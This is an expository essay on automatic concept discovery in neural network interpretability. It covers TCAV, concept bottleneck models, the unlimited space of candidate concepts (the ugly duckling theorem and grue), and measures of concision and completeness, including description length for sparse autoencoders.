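# Automatic concept discovery as a route to interpretability without human labels

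## What a concept is and where human labels come in

Concept-based interpretability explains what neural networks do using concepts, such as "striped" or "legal language", instead of pixels, characters or the network's internal numbers. A doctor who wants to know why a network graded a knee X-ray as severe arthritis learns little from a map of influential pixels, and more from finding out that the grade depended on bone spurs. The established methods get their concepts from people. Automatic concept discovery attempts to get them from the data or the network itself, without a list drawn up in advance.

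How much human work automatic concept discovery saves depends partly on how a concept is defined, and researchers disagree on that. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), which introduced an early discovery method called ACE, lists desirable properties of concepts instead of giving a precise definition, on the grounds that doing so "is not easy". *SurroCBM* (2023) mentions three definitions, two of which require some geometry.

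### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, and one can treat the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Real layers often have hundreds or thousands. Suppose a layer has only two, and four photographs give these activations:

| Photograph | First number | Second number | Sum |
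|---|---|---|---|
| Plain horse | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Zebra | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Plain shirt | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Striped shirt | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Neither number alone separates striped photographs from plain ones. The first is higher for the plain shirt than for the zebra, and the second is higher for the plain horse than for the striped shirt. But going from plain to striped adds 2 to both numbers each time. So the vector (1, 1) is a direction for "striped" in this layer, and moving an activation along it corresponds to more stripes. Multiplying each entry of an activation by the matching entry of the vector and adding the results, which here just sums the two numbers, measures how striped the photograph is. A cut-off of 7 separates the two groups.

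Something like this happens in real networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, from networks that represent words as vectors. "King" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", so one gender vector leads from the male word to the female one in both pairs. This regularity doesn't always hold. One set of word vectors scored 75% on a test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger test. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions. It has clear exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

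### Four meanings of "concept"

In the simplest sense, a concept is a set of things. "Striped" is the set of all striped things or, in practice, a folder of pictures of them. A folder is easy to give to a machine, and nobody has to write a definition. But it can be ambiguous. If every striped thing in the folder happens to be a zebra, the folder fits "zebra" just as well. "Sarcastic" is harder to represent as a set because it depends on context. "What a lovely day" is sarcastic in a downpour but sincere in sunshine, so the set has to include each remark's circumstances as well as its words.

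"Concept" can instead mean the rule that sorts things into the set. Philosophers long took such rules to be definitions. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man, and anyone who meets both conditions is a bachelor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* reports that few attempts at such definitions have succeeded, and none without controversy. "Parallel bands of alternating colour" defines "striped" fairly well, though a ploughed field might be a borderline case. "Sarcastic" is harder to define. "Saying the opposite of what you mean" leaves out "Some people know how to close a door", which is true but still sarcastic when said to someone who has just left one open. Psychologists have proposed a looser kind of rule, under which a thing belongs if it has enough of the typical properties. This helps explain why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify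 them as fruit more quickly. For a machine, the rule need not be one that anybody could write down, since a trained classifier is also a rule.

A third meaning of "concept" is a direction in activation space, such as (1, 1) in the toy layer. An input can have more or less of it, and it belongs to one layer of one network. If the network is replaced, the direction has to be found again, even though the set of striped things hasn't changed. There may be no such direction, and whether one is found can depend on how people frame the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear classifiers using its activations could tell white stones from black only 62–75% of the time but reached 99% at telling "my" stones from "yours". There is no obvious reason to expect a single direction for sarcasm, because mock praise and weary understatement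 could easily lie in different parts of the space. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé, 2022) allows for this by letting a concept's examples fall into several clusters and representing the concept by a region that covers them.

Finally, a concept can be a latent variable, something unobserved that a statistical model includes to explain the observed data. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden random variables that generate the activations, so discovering concepts means inferring them from the activations. "Striped" would be one such variable, alongside others for shape and lighting. Sarcasm fits this meaning better than the other three because a speaker's intent is a hidden cause of the words. This approach assumes that the data were generated in the way the statistical model describes.

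The four meanings are related, which may be why authors switch between them. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) pairs each set with the attributes its members share, so adding "can hunt" to the attributes of birds shrinks the set to birds of prey. Each attribute is a direction with a cut-off, which gives a rule for membership in a set, as with the cut-off of 7 above. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) connects latent variables to directions. A latent concept has a direction if switching that variable, with everything else held fixed, always shifts the network's representation along the same vector, by a positive amount that can vary. These connections are not guaranteed, since a latent variable may have no direction and several rules may define the same set.

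A further disagreement, which matters more for automatic discovery, is whether a concept must be understandable to people. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, include this requirement in their definition. Barez and colleagues define a concept more widely, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that people may or may not have a way to describe. Under the narrower definition, a machine could not be said to have found a concept until someone had confirmed that it made sense. The wider definition suits automatic discovery better, so here a concept is a way of grouping things, or a variable describing them, that can serve as a unit of explanation, whether or not people understand it.

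### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method for testing whether a trained network uses a given concept, called TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"). The user starts with a hunch, say that stripes matter when the network recognises zebras, and collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations at some layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. In the toy layer, the boundary is the line where the two numbers add up to 7, and *v* points along (1, 1).

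The next step is to see what happens to the zebra score when an activation moves a little way along *v*. Write *f*(*x*) for the activation of picture *x*, and *h* for the function by which the remaining layers turn an activation into a zebra score. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is the directional derivative

S(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

and a positive value means that slightly more "striped" gives a higher zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this holds:

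TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S(*x*) > 0) / (all zebra pictures)

If S is positive for 45 zebra pictures out of 50, the score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a tiny positive effect in every picture would give a score of 1.

Any set of pictures will produce a vector, even if the pictures are unrelated. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test ruled out a "dotted" vector that had scored high for zebras at one layer. Most of the results that passed were sensible, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and some were uncomfortable, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron". Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered for recognising dumbbells.

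The more convincing evidence comes from an experiment with a known answer. The team trained networks on photographs with captions written into the image, some reliable and some not, and then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. TCAV scores closely tracked the result. Fifty crowdworkers tried to answer the same question using saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

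Still, the team knew to test for captions because it had added them. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) that a TCAV score shows only that a concept is related to a prediction. The concept that mattered most may be one nobody thought to test.

### Concept bottleneck models

One can also build the concepts in from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network in two parts. The first part, *g*, turns an input *x* into a short list of concept values, and the second, *f*, makes its prediction from those values and nothing else. Every training example carries the right answer *y* and also human labels *c* for each concept. In the version that trains both parts together, the quantity to minimise, added up over the training examples, is

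task loss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ · Σⱼ concept loss(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

The task loss penalises wrong predictions, and the concept loss penalises concept values that differ from the human labels. The weight λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. One can also train *g* on the labels first and then *f* on its output, or train the two independently.

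Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck model was no less accurate than a standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, it misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the standard network, and in about 24% when its two parts were trained separately. The bottleneck also lets a user correct the model. Replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

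The bottleneck also identified the chosen concepts more accurately than the TCAV approach of searching for them in a finished network. Linear classifiers on a standard network's activations got about 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Training on concepts therefore helps when people already know which ones they want.

Giving a neuron a human label does not determine what it encodes, though. When the team set λ very low on the X-rays, supplying the true concept values made predictions slightly worse, so the second part of the network must have learned to depend on something other than the concepts as doctors understand them. Researchers use the term leakage for the general problem of concept values carrying information that helps the prediction but is not part of the concept.

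### Where people come in

Behind both methods there is a good deal of human work, of four kinds.

People choose the concepts, which can be easy in medicine, where doctors already grade arthritis by an agreed list of signs. Choosing them is much harder when the concern is a failure that nobody has foreseen. Barez and colleagues suggest that methods that discover concepts may be more useful for safety work than methods that need people to specify them.

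People supply the examples of each concept. For TCAV, collecting them may take an afternoon with a search engine. A concept bottleneck model needs a label for every concept on every training example, which means more than 360,000 labels for 36,369 X-rays and ten concepts. Such labels can also be inaccurate. The bird attributes were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label.

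People name the concepts a method finds. With TCAV and the supervised bottleneck, this takes no extra effort, since whoever chose "striped" has already named it. When concepts are discovered automatically, naming becomes a separate task, which the software library *Interpreto* (2025) places after concept learning. This step can delay the whole process. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) removes the need for a list of concepts and for labelled examples, but its main limitation is that someone must then look through the pictures that most strongly activate each concept and decide what they have in common. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, find that unsupervised vision methods generally still require this work.

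People also check the result. For a supervised bottleneck, researchers compare its concept values with human labels held out from training. Without labels, they may ask people to judge the concepts directly. The survey in *FaCT* (2025) asks participants to rate 46 collections of images from 1 to 5 on how well each forms a single understandable concept. Its instructions include an example that is easy to see but hard to name, so participants can rate a concept highly even if it has no name.

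"Without human labelling" can mean that people are spared one or more of these four jobs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the label-free bottleneck as a method in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, replaces human annotation. People neither choose the concepts nor supply the examples, and the proposed concepts already have names. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions, needs no list of concepts, but the directions it finds have no names. Both methods count as label-free even though they remove different work, so the following sections state which of the four jobs each method leaves to people.

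## Why the space of possible concepts has no practical limit

A machine can't remove the need to choose concepts by testing every possible one with a method such as TCAV. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* gives the usual reason, which is that the space of concepts to query can be unlimited or, in some settings, unclear. An unlimited space has too many candidates to test, even when they are well defined, as with all the sets that one can define with ten yes-or-no questions. In an unclear space, nobody can say what the candidates are, even if there are few of them. For example, what makes a joke funny may depend on only a handful of things, but nobody has a list of them.

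The argument that a machine cannot simply search the space has four premises:

1. A few basic properties define more concepts than anyone could test.
2. There is no natural end to the basic properties, and in a network's activation space every direction is a candidate.
3. If all these concepts count equally, no two things are more alike than any other two.
4. Any finite collection of data fits many concepts that disagree about new cases.

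Together they imply that a machine needs a preference for some concepts over others before it can discover any, and that this preference does not come from the data alone.

### Counting sets

Three yes-or-no properties, such as striped, animal and indoors, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of thing, because a thing either has or lacks each property. In the simplest sense, a concept is a set that includes or leaves out each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Ten properties give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, a number with 309 digits. If a computer had tested a billion concepts a second since the Big Bang, the number tested so far would have 27 digits.

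Hardly anyone would want most of these sets. One of the 256 contains only striped animals indoors, plain animals outdoors and striped objects outdoors. Allowing only the sets that "and" can define, such as "striped animals" or "plain things indoors", makes the search manageable when the list of properties is short. Each property is then required, ruled out or ignored, so three properties give 3³ = 27 sets and ten give 59,049, which a computer could easily test. With the 112 attributes of the bird photographs, however, "and" alone defines about 3 × 10⁵³ sets. Allowing at most two attributes at a time reduces the number to about 25,000. Each of these restrictions makes the search easier by excluding some concepts, but nothing in the photographs justifies excluding them.

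Every combination of the three properties using "and", "or" and "not", however long, picks out one of the 256 sets. The space grows without limit when we keep adding new properties, and any scale of measurement supplies as many as we like. The philosopher Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, gives an example with weights: "weighing between one and *r* kilograms" is a different property for every number *r* between three and four. Relations between things also supply new properties, since "next to a striped thing" leads to "next to something that is next to a striped thing", and so on.

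### Counting directions

In activation space, the candidate concepts are directions. There are infinitely many of them, but two directions that are very close together measure practically the same thing, so a fairer count includes only directions that are clearly distinct. Perpendicular directions are the clearest case, because moving along one leaves the measurement along the other unchanged. A layer with *n* numbers has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions.

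The mathematicians Kainen and Kůrková, in *Quasiorthogonal Dimension*, ask how many directions fit if they need only be nearly perpendicular. They take vectors of length 1 and require the product of any two (multiply matching entries and add the results) to lie between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, all the angles are between about 84 and 96 degrees. If the tolerance ε is smaller than roughly 1/*n*, relaxing the rule gains nothing and the maximum is still *n*. For any fixed tolerance, however, the number that fit is at least

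e^(*n*ε²/2)

which grows exponentially with *n*. To see why, imagine choosing the directions one at a time. Each choice rules out the directions that lean too far towards it or away from it, which form two caps on opposite sides of the sphere of all directions. In high dimensions almost all of the sphere's surface lies near the equator between the caps, and each cap covers at most e^(−*n*ε²/2) of it. So the sphere cannot fill up until the number of choices comes close to the formula's value, give or take a factor of two.

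Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, lists the sizes of real language models, which show how much the formula promises in practice:

| Model | Numbers per activation, and so perpendicular directions | Nearly perpendicular directions that the formula guarantees (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 768 | 47 |
| LLaMA-1 (7B) | 4,096 | about 780 million |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

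For BERT, a small early model, the guarantee adds nothing, because 768 dimensions already hold 768 exactly perpendicular directions. The often-cited Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is weaker still. Luisto calculates that, at this tolerance, it guarantees more than *n* directions in *n* dimensions only once *n* reaches about 30,000. Luisto estimates that one can actually construct between a thousand and a hundred thousand nearly perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions. Nobody knows the true maximum, and finding it is a variant of the unsolved problem of how densely spheres can pack. So the common claim that networks have exponentially many directions available is true of large models but doubtful for small ones.

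Even for a small model, the number of directions to test has no practical limit. The count of a hundred thousand covers only the directions that fit together in one set. A machine could test all of those, but rotating the whole set leaves every angle within it unchanged and produces another set that is just as good, and there are infinitely many rotations.

### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem rules out the most obvious way to measure similarity, which is to count the concepts that two things share. We therefore can't use this count to find the sensible concepts among so many candidates by checking which ones group similar things together.

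For any two of the 8 kinds of thing, 64 of the 256 sets contain both, because each of the other six kinds can be either included or left out, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Another 64 sets contain only the first kind, 64 contain only the second, and 64 contain neither. Blumson takes similarity to be the number of properties that two things share, divided by the number that at least one of them has, which is 64/192, or one third, for every pair. An ugly duckling is therefore exactly as similar to a swan as one swan is to another, as long as the two swans differ in some way.

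The theorem is only arithmetic. It leads to the absurd conclusion about swans if we also assume that every set counts as a property and that similarity depends only on how many properties two things share.

Blumson shows that several ways of giving up the first assumption and admitting fewer properties fail, although this is most people's instinct. Excluding properties that nothing has makes no difference, since no two things shared them. If only the 8 kinds themselves count as properties, different kinds always have zero similarity. The philosopher David Armstrong's influential theory allows properties to combine by "and" but excludes any that amount to an "or" of two others. Suppose "striped" and "animal" are both properties. Zebras exist, so "striped animal" is a property too. But "striped" applies to exactly the same things as "striped, or a striped animal", which is an "or" of two properties,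 so the theory has to exclude "striped". It follows that, under this theory, nothing can have more than one property.

Counting only basic properties looks more promising, but the result depends on which ones are basic. Call a thing "matched" if it is either a striped animal or a plain non-animal:

| | Animal | Striped | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain horse | yes | no | no |
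| Striped shirt | no | yes | no |
| Plain shirt | no | no | yes |

If "animal" and "striped" are the basic properties, the zebra agrees with the striped shirt on one and with the plain shirt on neither. The reverse is true if the basic properties are "animal" and "matched", where "matched" means "a striped animal or a non-striped non-animal". Either pair is enough to tell all four things apart. "Matched" seems artificial because its definition needs an "or", but someone who started with "animal" and "matched" would have to define "striped" as "a matched animal or an unmatched non-animal".

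Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but weight them differently, so that sharing "red or orange" can count for more than sharing "yellow or purple". This avoids the absurd conclusion, provided that something fixes the weights. Some philosophers think that nature fixes them. Nelson Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of a 1972 essay, argues instead that a property's importance varies with context and interests. In his example of luggage at an airport check-in, a passer-by may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination. The disagreement matters less for machine discovery than it might seem, because on either view the weights have to come from something other than a count of shared properties.

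### Grue

The ugly duckling theorem concerns things whose properties are known, whereas Goodman's *The New Riddle of Induction* concerns predictions about things nobody has examined.

Suppose every emerald examined before some time *t* has been green. That seems to be good evidence that the next one will be green too. Now define a new word, "grue". A thing examined before *t* is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But for the next emerald, examined after *t*, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

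Goodman argues that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a speaker starts with. This is his answer to the objection that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. He introduces a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise".

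Goodman takes it for granted that the evidence favors green, and asks what makes it the better prediction. His example proves that the difference cannot lie in the logical form of the two claims or in the number of cases that agree with them, since these are the same for both. As he puts it, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later proved a general theorem that covers both the emeralds and the duckling.

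The same thing happens with directions, without any strange words. In the toy layer of the previous section, the direction (1, 1) with a cut-off of 7 separated the two striped photographs from the two plain ones. The direction (2, 1) with a cut-off of 10 also separates them, giving the plain photographs 6 and 9 and the striped ones 12 and 15. A new photograph with the activation (5, 1) scores 6 on the first direction, which makes it plain, and 11 on the second, which makes it striped. Finding out whether the photograph is striped would settle that case, but many other directions would still fit all five photographs. A common type of classifier chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which here means (1, 1), but this rule, though reasonable, comes from the classifier's designers.

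Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, objects that in ordinary circumstances facts distinguish green from grue. An emerald's colour depends on its chemistry, which does not depend on when somebody looks at the stone. On Norton's view, Goodman's argument defeats only methods that cannot use such facts, such as counting the cases that agree. Goodman had considered something similar. Evidence that all iron conducts electricity makes it more reasonable to generalise from one piece of copper to all copper, because it supports the broader claim that samples of the same material are alike in conductivity. But the same evidence fits equally well with the claim that things are alike in conductivity if they are made of the same material or lie on the same desk, so one still has to know which broader claim to trust.

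Norton seems right that people who know some chemistry have no trouble with grue. But an algorithm that receives only a table of activations has no such background knowledge, so it is much closer to the methods that Norton agrees grue defeats. It can use background facts only if someone supplies them or it learns them from other data, and learning them raises the same problem.

### Attempts to shorten the list

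A network's finite size limits how many separate concepts it can use at once, but it does not identify which directions represent them, so a search would still have to find those directions among all the others. *Representational Capacity* (2026) expresses the limit as an upper bound on the number of nearly perpendicular directions, given the size of the model's activations and how far from perpendicular the directions may be. The number in use could be much smaller. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes the exponential number of directions as a geometric possibility, which does not prove that a trained model uses them all. It also warns that a huge dictionary of directions may be hard to read when many of them are active at once. For example, if ten other concepts are active at full strength and each overlaps by 0.1 with the one being measured, their overlaps can add up to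 1, as much as that concept would contribute if it were present.

A better objection is that only the concepts the model uses matter. This rules out many concepts, such as "indoors" when its direction makes no difference to a zebra score. But if "uses" means only that the network has a direction for the concept, it rules out very few. In the toy layer, a straight line can separate 14 of the 16 possible groupings of the four photographs, all except "matched" and its opposite. In a layer with 768 numbers, a flat boundary can separate any grouping of up to 769 photographs, unless their activations happen to line up in a special way. TCAV typically uses far fewer photographs, which is why any folder of pictures yields a vector.

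"Uses" could instead mean that moving along the direction changes the output. Suppose the zebra score in the toy layer rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and by 2 for each unit of the second. Moving along a direction (*a*, *b*) then changes the score by *a* + 2*b*, which is zero only along the line through (2, −1). Every other direction counts as used, and half of all directions raise the score. Keeping only the direction with the largest effect is too restrictive. For steps of equal length, that direction is (1, 2), which is just the direction of a higher zebra score and doesn't explain how the network recognises zebras. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* accordingly requires concepts to be meaningful and coherent as well as important.

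The most practical objection is that people have already done much of the sorting through language, but a dictionary leaves out many useful concepts. A large one has a few hundred thousand entries, so a machine could test them all, and this would exclude "grue", "matched" and nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ sets. Goodman's answer to his own riddle was similar, that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue". But many useful concepts need a phrase, such as "bone spurs", and 10,000 common words make a trillion three-word sequences. Somebody has to decide which phrases to test and may pick the wrong ones, such as "black" and "white" for the Othello network. A dictionary also leaves out any concept that the network uses but people have never named.

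Language therefore provides a well-tested preference, but one tested on human purposes. Other preferences are easier to overlook. The ACE algorithm, for example, treats two pieces of an image as similar if a trained network gives them similar activations, and that network learned from photographs that people had labelled. A method with no such preference has no basis for choosing one set of concepts over another, and theorists have proved related impossibility results for unsupervised learning, which is learning from data without labels. Preferences need not be arbitrary, however. Weight is the right thing for the pilot to care about, and a preference for concepts can likewise suit its purpose well or badly. Researchers most often build in two preferences, that the set of concepts should be small and that it should account for what the model does.

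## What makes a set of concepts concise and relevant

A set of concepts can be concise because it contains few concepts or because few of them apply to any one input. Suppose a collection of photographs contains equal numbers of striped animals, plain animals, striped objects and plain objects. The concepts "animal" and "striped" tell the four kinds apart, and on average one of the two applies to a photograph, since both apply to a zebra and neither to a plain shirt. The concepts "striped animal", "plain animal" and "striped object" also tell them apart, because none of the three applies to a plain object. This second set has three concepts instead of two, but at most one applies to any photograph, and the average falls to 0.75.

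In work on sparse autoencoders, D is the number of entries in the dictionary and L₀ is the average number active on an input. A small D makes the whole dictionary easier to read, while a small L₀ makes a single prediction easier to explain. Neither number measures relevance, because a set of concepts can be small by both measures and still be unrelated to what the network does.

### Simple rules in human learning

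A single concept can also be simple or complicated, and psychologists have tested which kind people learn more easily. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) had people learn to sort eight items into two groups of four. The items differed in three two-valued features, such as size (big or small), color (black or white) and shape (triangle or square). The 70 ways to choose the four members of a group reduce to six types, because many have the same logical form. For example, "black" and "big" are both rules about one feature.

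People learned the one-feature rules most easily. They found it harder to learn rules about two features, such as putting black squares and white triangles in one group and everything else in the other. Three types that involve all three features were harder still. The hardest type was the one in which changing any one feature of any item moves it to the other group, so people more or less have to memorise every item. Later experimenters found the same order.

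Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that a concept's difficulty depends on the length of the shortest formula that defines it using "and", "or" and "not". Length is the number of feature mentions in the formula, so "black" has length one, "black and square, or white and triangle" has length four, and the hardest type has length ten. Feldman tested this on a wider range of concepts, with three or four features. People looked at pictures of "amoebas" that varied in features such as the shape and size of their nuclei, and learned to recognise one species (Chater, *The logic of human learning*, 2000). Formula length predicted difficulty well.

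The fit isn't exact. "Black and square, or white and big" also has only four mentions, but it belongs to one of the three harder types. The order of difficulty depends on the features too. When the items are colour patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, which people struggle to attend to separately, the two-feature rule becomes harder than the three types that normally come after it. Theories in which people store individual examples instead of forming a rule had predicted this reversal. Feldman's later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, acknowledges that most theories of concept learning were of that kind.

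People seem to prefer short rules, but how short a rule is depends on which features they can pick out. "Matched", which covers striped animals and plain non-animals, would be a one-feature rule for anyone who saw matchedness directly. These experiments also test only how easily people learn a concept when told which items belong to it, not whether the concept is worth learning.

### Importance and completeness

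One way to find the relevant concepts is to test how much each matters to a prediction, as TCAV does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this can miss concepts that work together. Suppose a network accepts only photographs of striped animals and plain objects. Adding stripes raises the score of an animal and lowers the score of an object. If the accepted photographs are split evenly between the two kinds, the TCAV score for "striped" is 0.5, which TCAV treats as no effect. The same is true of "animal", yet the two concepts together determine every answer the network gives. Conversely, ten concepts might all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of the network's performance unexplained.

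Yeh and colleagues therefore measure a whole set of concepts at once, by how much of the network's performance it can recover. They call this completeness. As before, write *f*(*x*) for the activation of input *x* and *h* for the remaining layers of the network. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as patches of an image, and measure each part's activation along the direction of each concept, replacing low values with zero. This gives a list of concept scores, *v*(*x*).
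2. Train a small network, *g*, to turn the concept scores back into an activation.
3. Feed that activation to *h* and see how often the answer is right.

The completeness of the set is

η = (max over *g* of P[*h*(*g*(*v*(*x*))) is right] − *r*) / (P[*h*(*f*(*x*)) is right] − *r*)

where P is the proportion of test inputs and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they recover all of the network's accuracy. For the network that accepts matched photographs, "striped" has a completeness of 0, and so does "animal", but the pair has a completeness of 1. Yeh and colleagues give a more general example in which any number of yes-or-no concepts determine the answer together, and leaving out just one reduces the completeness from 1 to 0.

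*g* doesn't need to be trained in the simplest case, where there is one yes-or-no concept and the network answers yes or no. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that the best strategy in this case is to guess the network's more common answer for inputs with the concept and its more common answer for inputs without it. If a network accepts 90% of striped photographs and 10% of plain ones, knowing only whether a photograph is striped is enough to predict the network's answer 90% of the time. For larger sets of concepts, training *g* can take a long time.

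Yeh and colleagues tried their method on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. To divide the credit, they adapted the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out the gains of a joint effort. The importance of concept *i* in a set of *m* concepts is

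*s*ᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (*m* − |S| − 1)! / *m*! ] · [ η(S with *i*) − η(S) ]

where S runs over all the sets of the other concepts. In words, add the concepts one at a time in every possible order, and average how much the completeness rises when *i* joins. "Striped" and "animal" get half each in the matched example, because whichever joins last accounts for the entire rise.

Two of the film-review concepts were outright condemnation, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and milder negativity, with words such as "not" and "too". The milder concept had the higher importance, 0.306 against 0.280. But when the researchers added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review, condemnation lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while milder negativity lowered it only to 0.364. The researchers guess that the milder concept helps with reviews that are less obviously negative.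 If so, the concept that changes predictions most isn't the one that matters most for the network's accuracy, and someone has to decide which kind of importance to use.

Completeness and small size can also favour a useless answer. For the network that accepts matched photographs, the sets discussed so far compare as follows:

| Set of concepts | Number of concepts | Average number that apply | Completeness |
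|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Matched | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Animal, striped | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Striped animal, plain animal, striped object | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |

"Matched" is the smallest complete set by either count, but it only restates which inputs the network accepts. In the toy layer, the direction that raises the zebra score is complete by itself for the same reason. Yeh and colleagues reduce the risk of choosing such concepts by also rewarding concepts that differ from one another and whose closest examples are similar. In a test on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which mattered, people shown examples of the discovered concepts recognised all five, compared with three for ACE. So completeness helps when combined with a preference for coherent concepts, at least when the right concepts are simple shapes.

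Which concepts count as relevant under completeness depends on the chosen task and test data. If a concept matters in one film review in 10,000, leaving it out lowers accuracy by at most 0.0001 and completeness by at most 0.00025, too little to notice. That may be acceptable for film reviews, but not when the purpose is to find a rare and dangerous failure. The formula also counts correct answers rather than agreement with the network, so a set can score 1 without explaining any of the network's mistakes. And *g* may combine the concepts in ways that the network doesn't.

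### The shortest total description

Counting bits puts the number of concepts and the number active at once on a single scale. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) does this for sparse autoencoders. Suppose you want to send someone an approximate copy of a network's activations. You send the dictionary once and then, for each activation, which entries are active and how strongly. The description length is the total number of bits sent. Among dictionaries that keep the error within an agreed limit, the best is the one with the shortest description length, which is a version of Occam's razor.

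If each strength takes B bits, the cost of one activation is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

because log₂ D bits are enough to name one entry out of D. One can save some bits by naming all the active entries as a group, since their order doesn't matter. Naming 50 entries out of 10,000 then takes log₂ of the number of possible groups of 50, or about 450 bits. Naming 20 out of 1,000,000 takes only about 338. The table compares two such dictionaries, assuming 7 bits for each strength and dictionary entries that consist of 768 numbers of 8 bits each:

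| | 10,000 entries, 50 active | 1,000,000 entries, 20 active |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active entries | 450 bits | 338 bits |
| Giving their strengths | 350 bits | 140 bits |
| Total for each activation | 800 bits | 478 bits |
| Sending the dictionary once | 61 million bits | 6.1 billion bits |
| Reading it, at a minute per entry | 4 working weeks | 8 working years |

The larger dictionary takes about 6 billion more bits to send but saves 322 bits on each activation, so it needs fewer bits in total after about 19 million activations. That isn't many for a language model, which produces an activation at each layer for every word or part of a word it processes. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore treat the size of the dictionary as negligible when there is enough data. It is not negligible for a person, who also needs to read the dictionary only once but will never look at enough explanations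 to make up for eight years of reading.

Description length rules out the most extreme dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an existing sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, with 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active at a time. By their formula, it needs 1,405 bits per activation, whereas sending the activation's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, the units in which the model reads text. They calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, but they multiply B, the bits per number, by log₂ D, where D is the number of entries. The formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The existing autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, though by a smaller margin. It also has an advantage in this comparison because it only approximates the activations, capturing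 93% of their variance.

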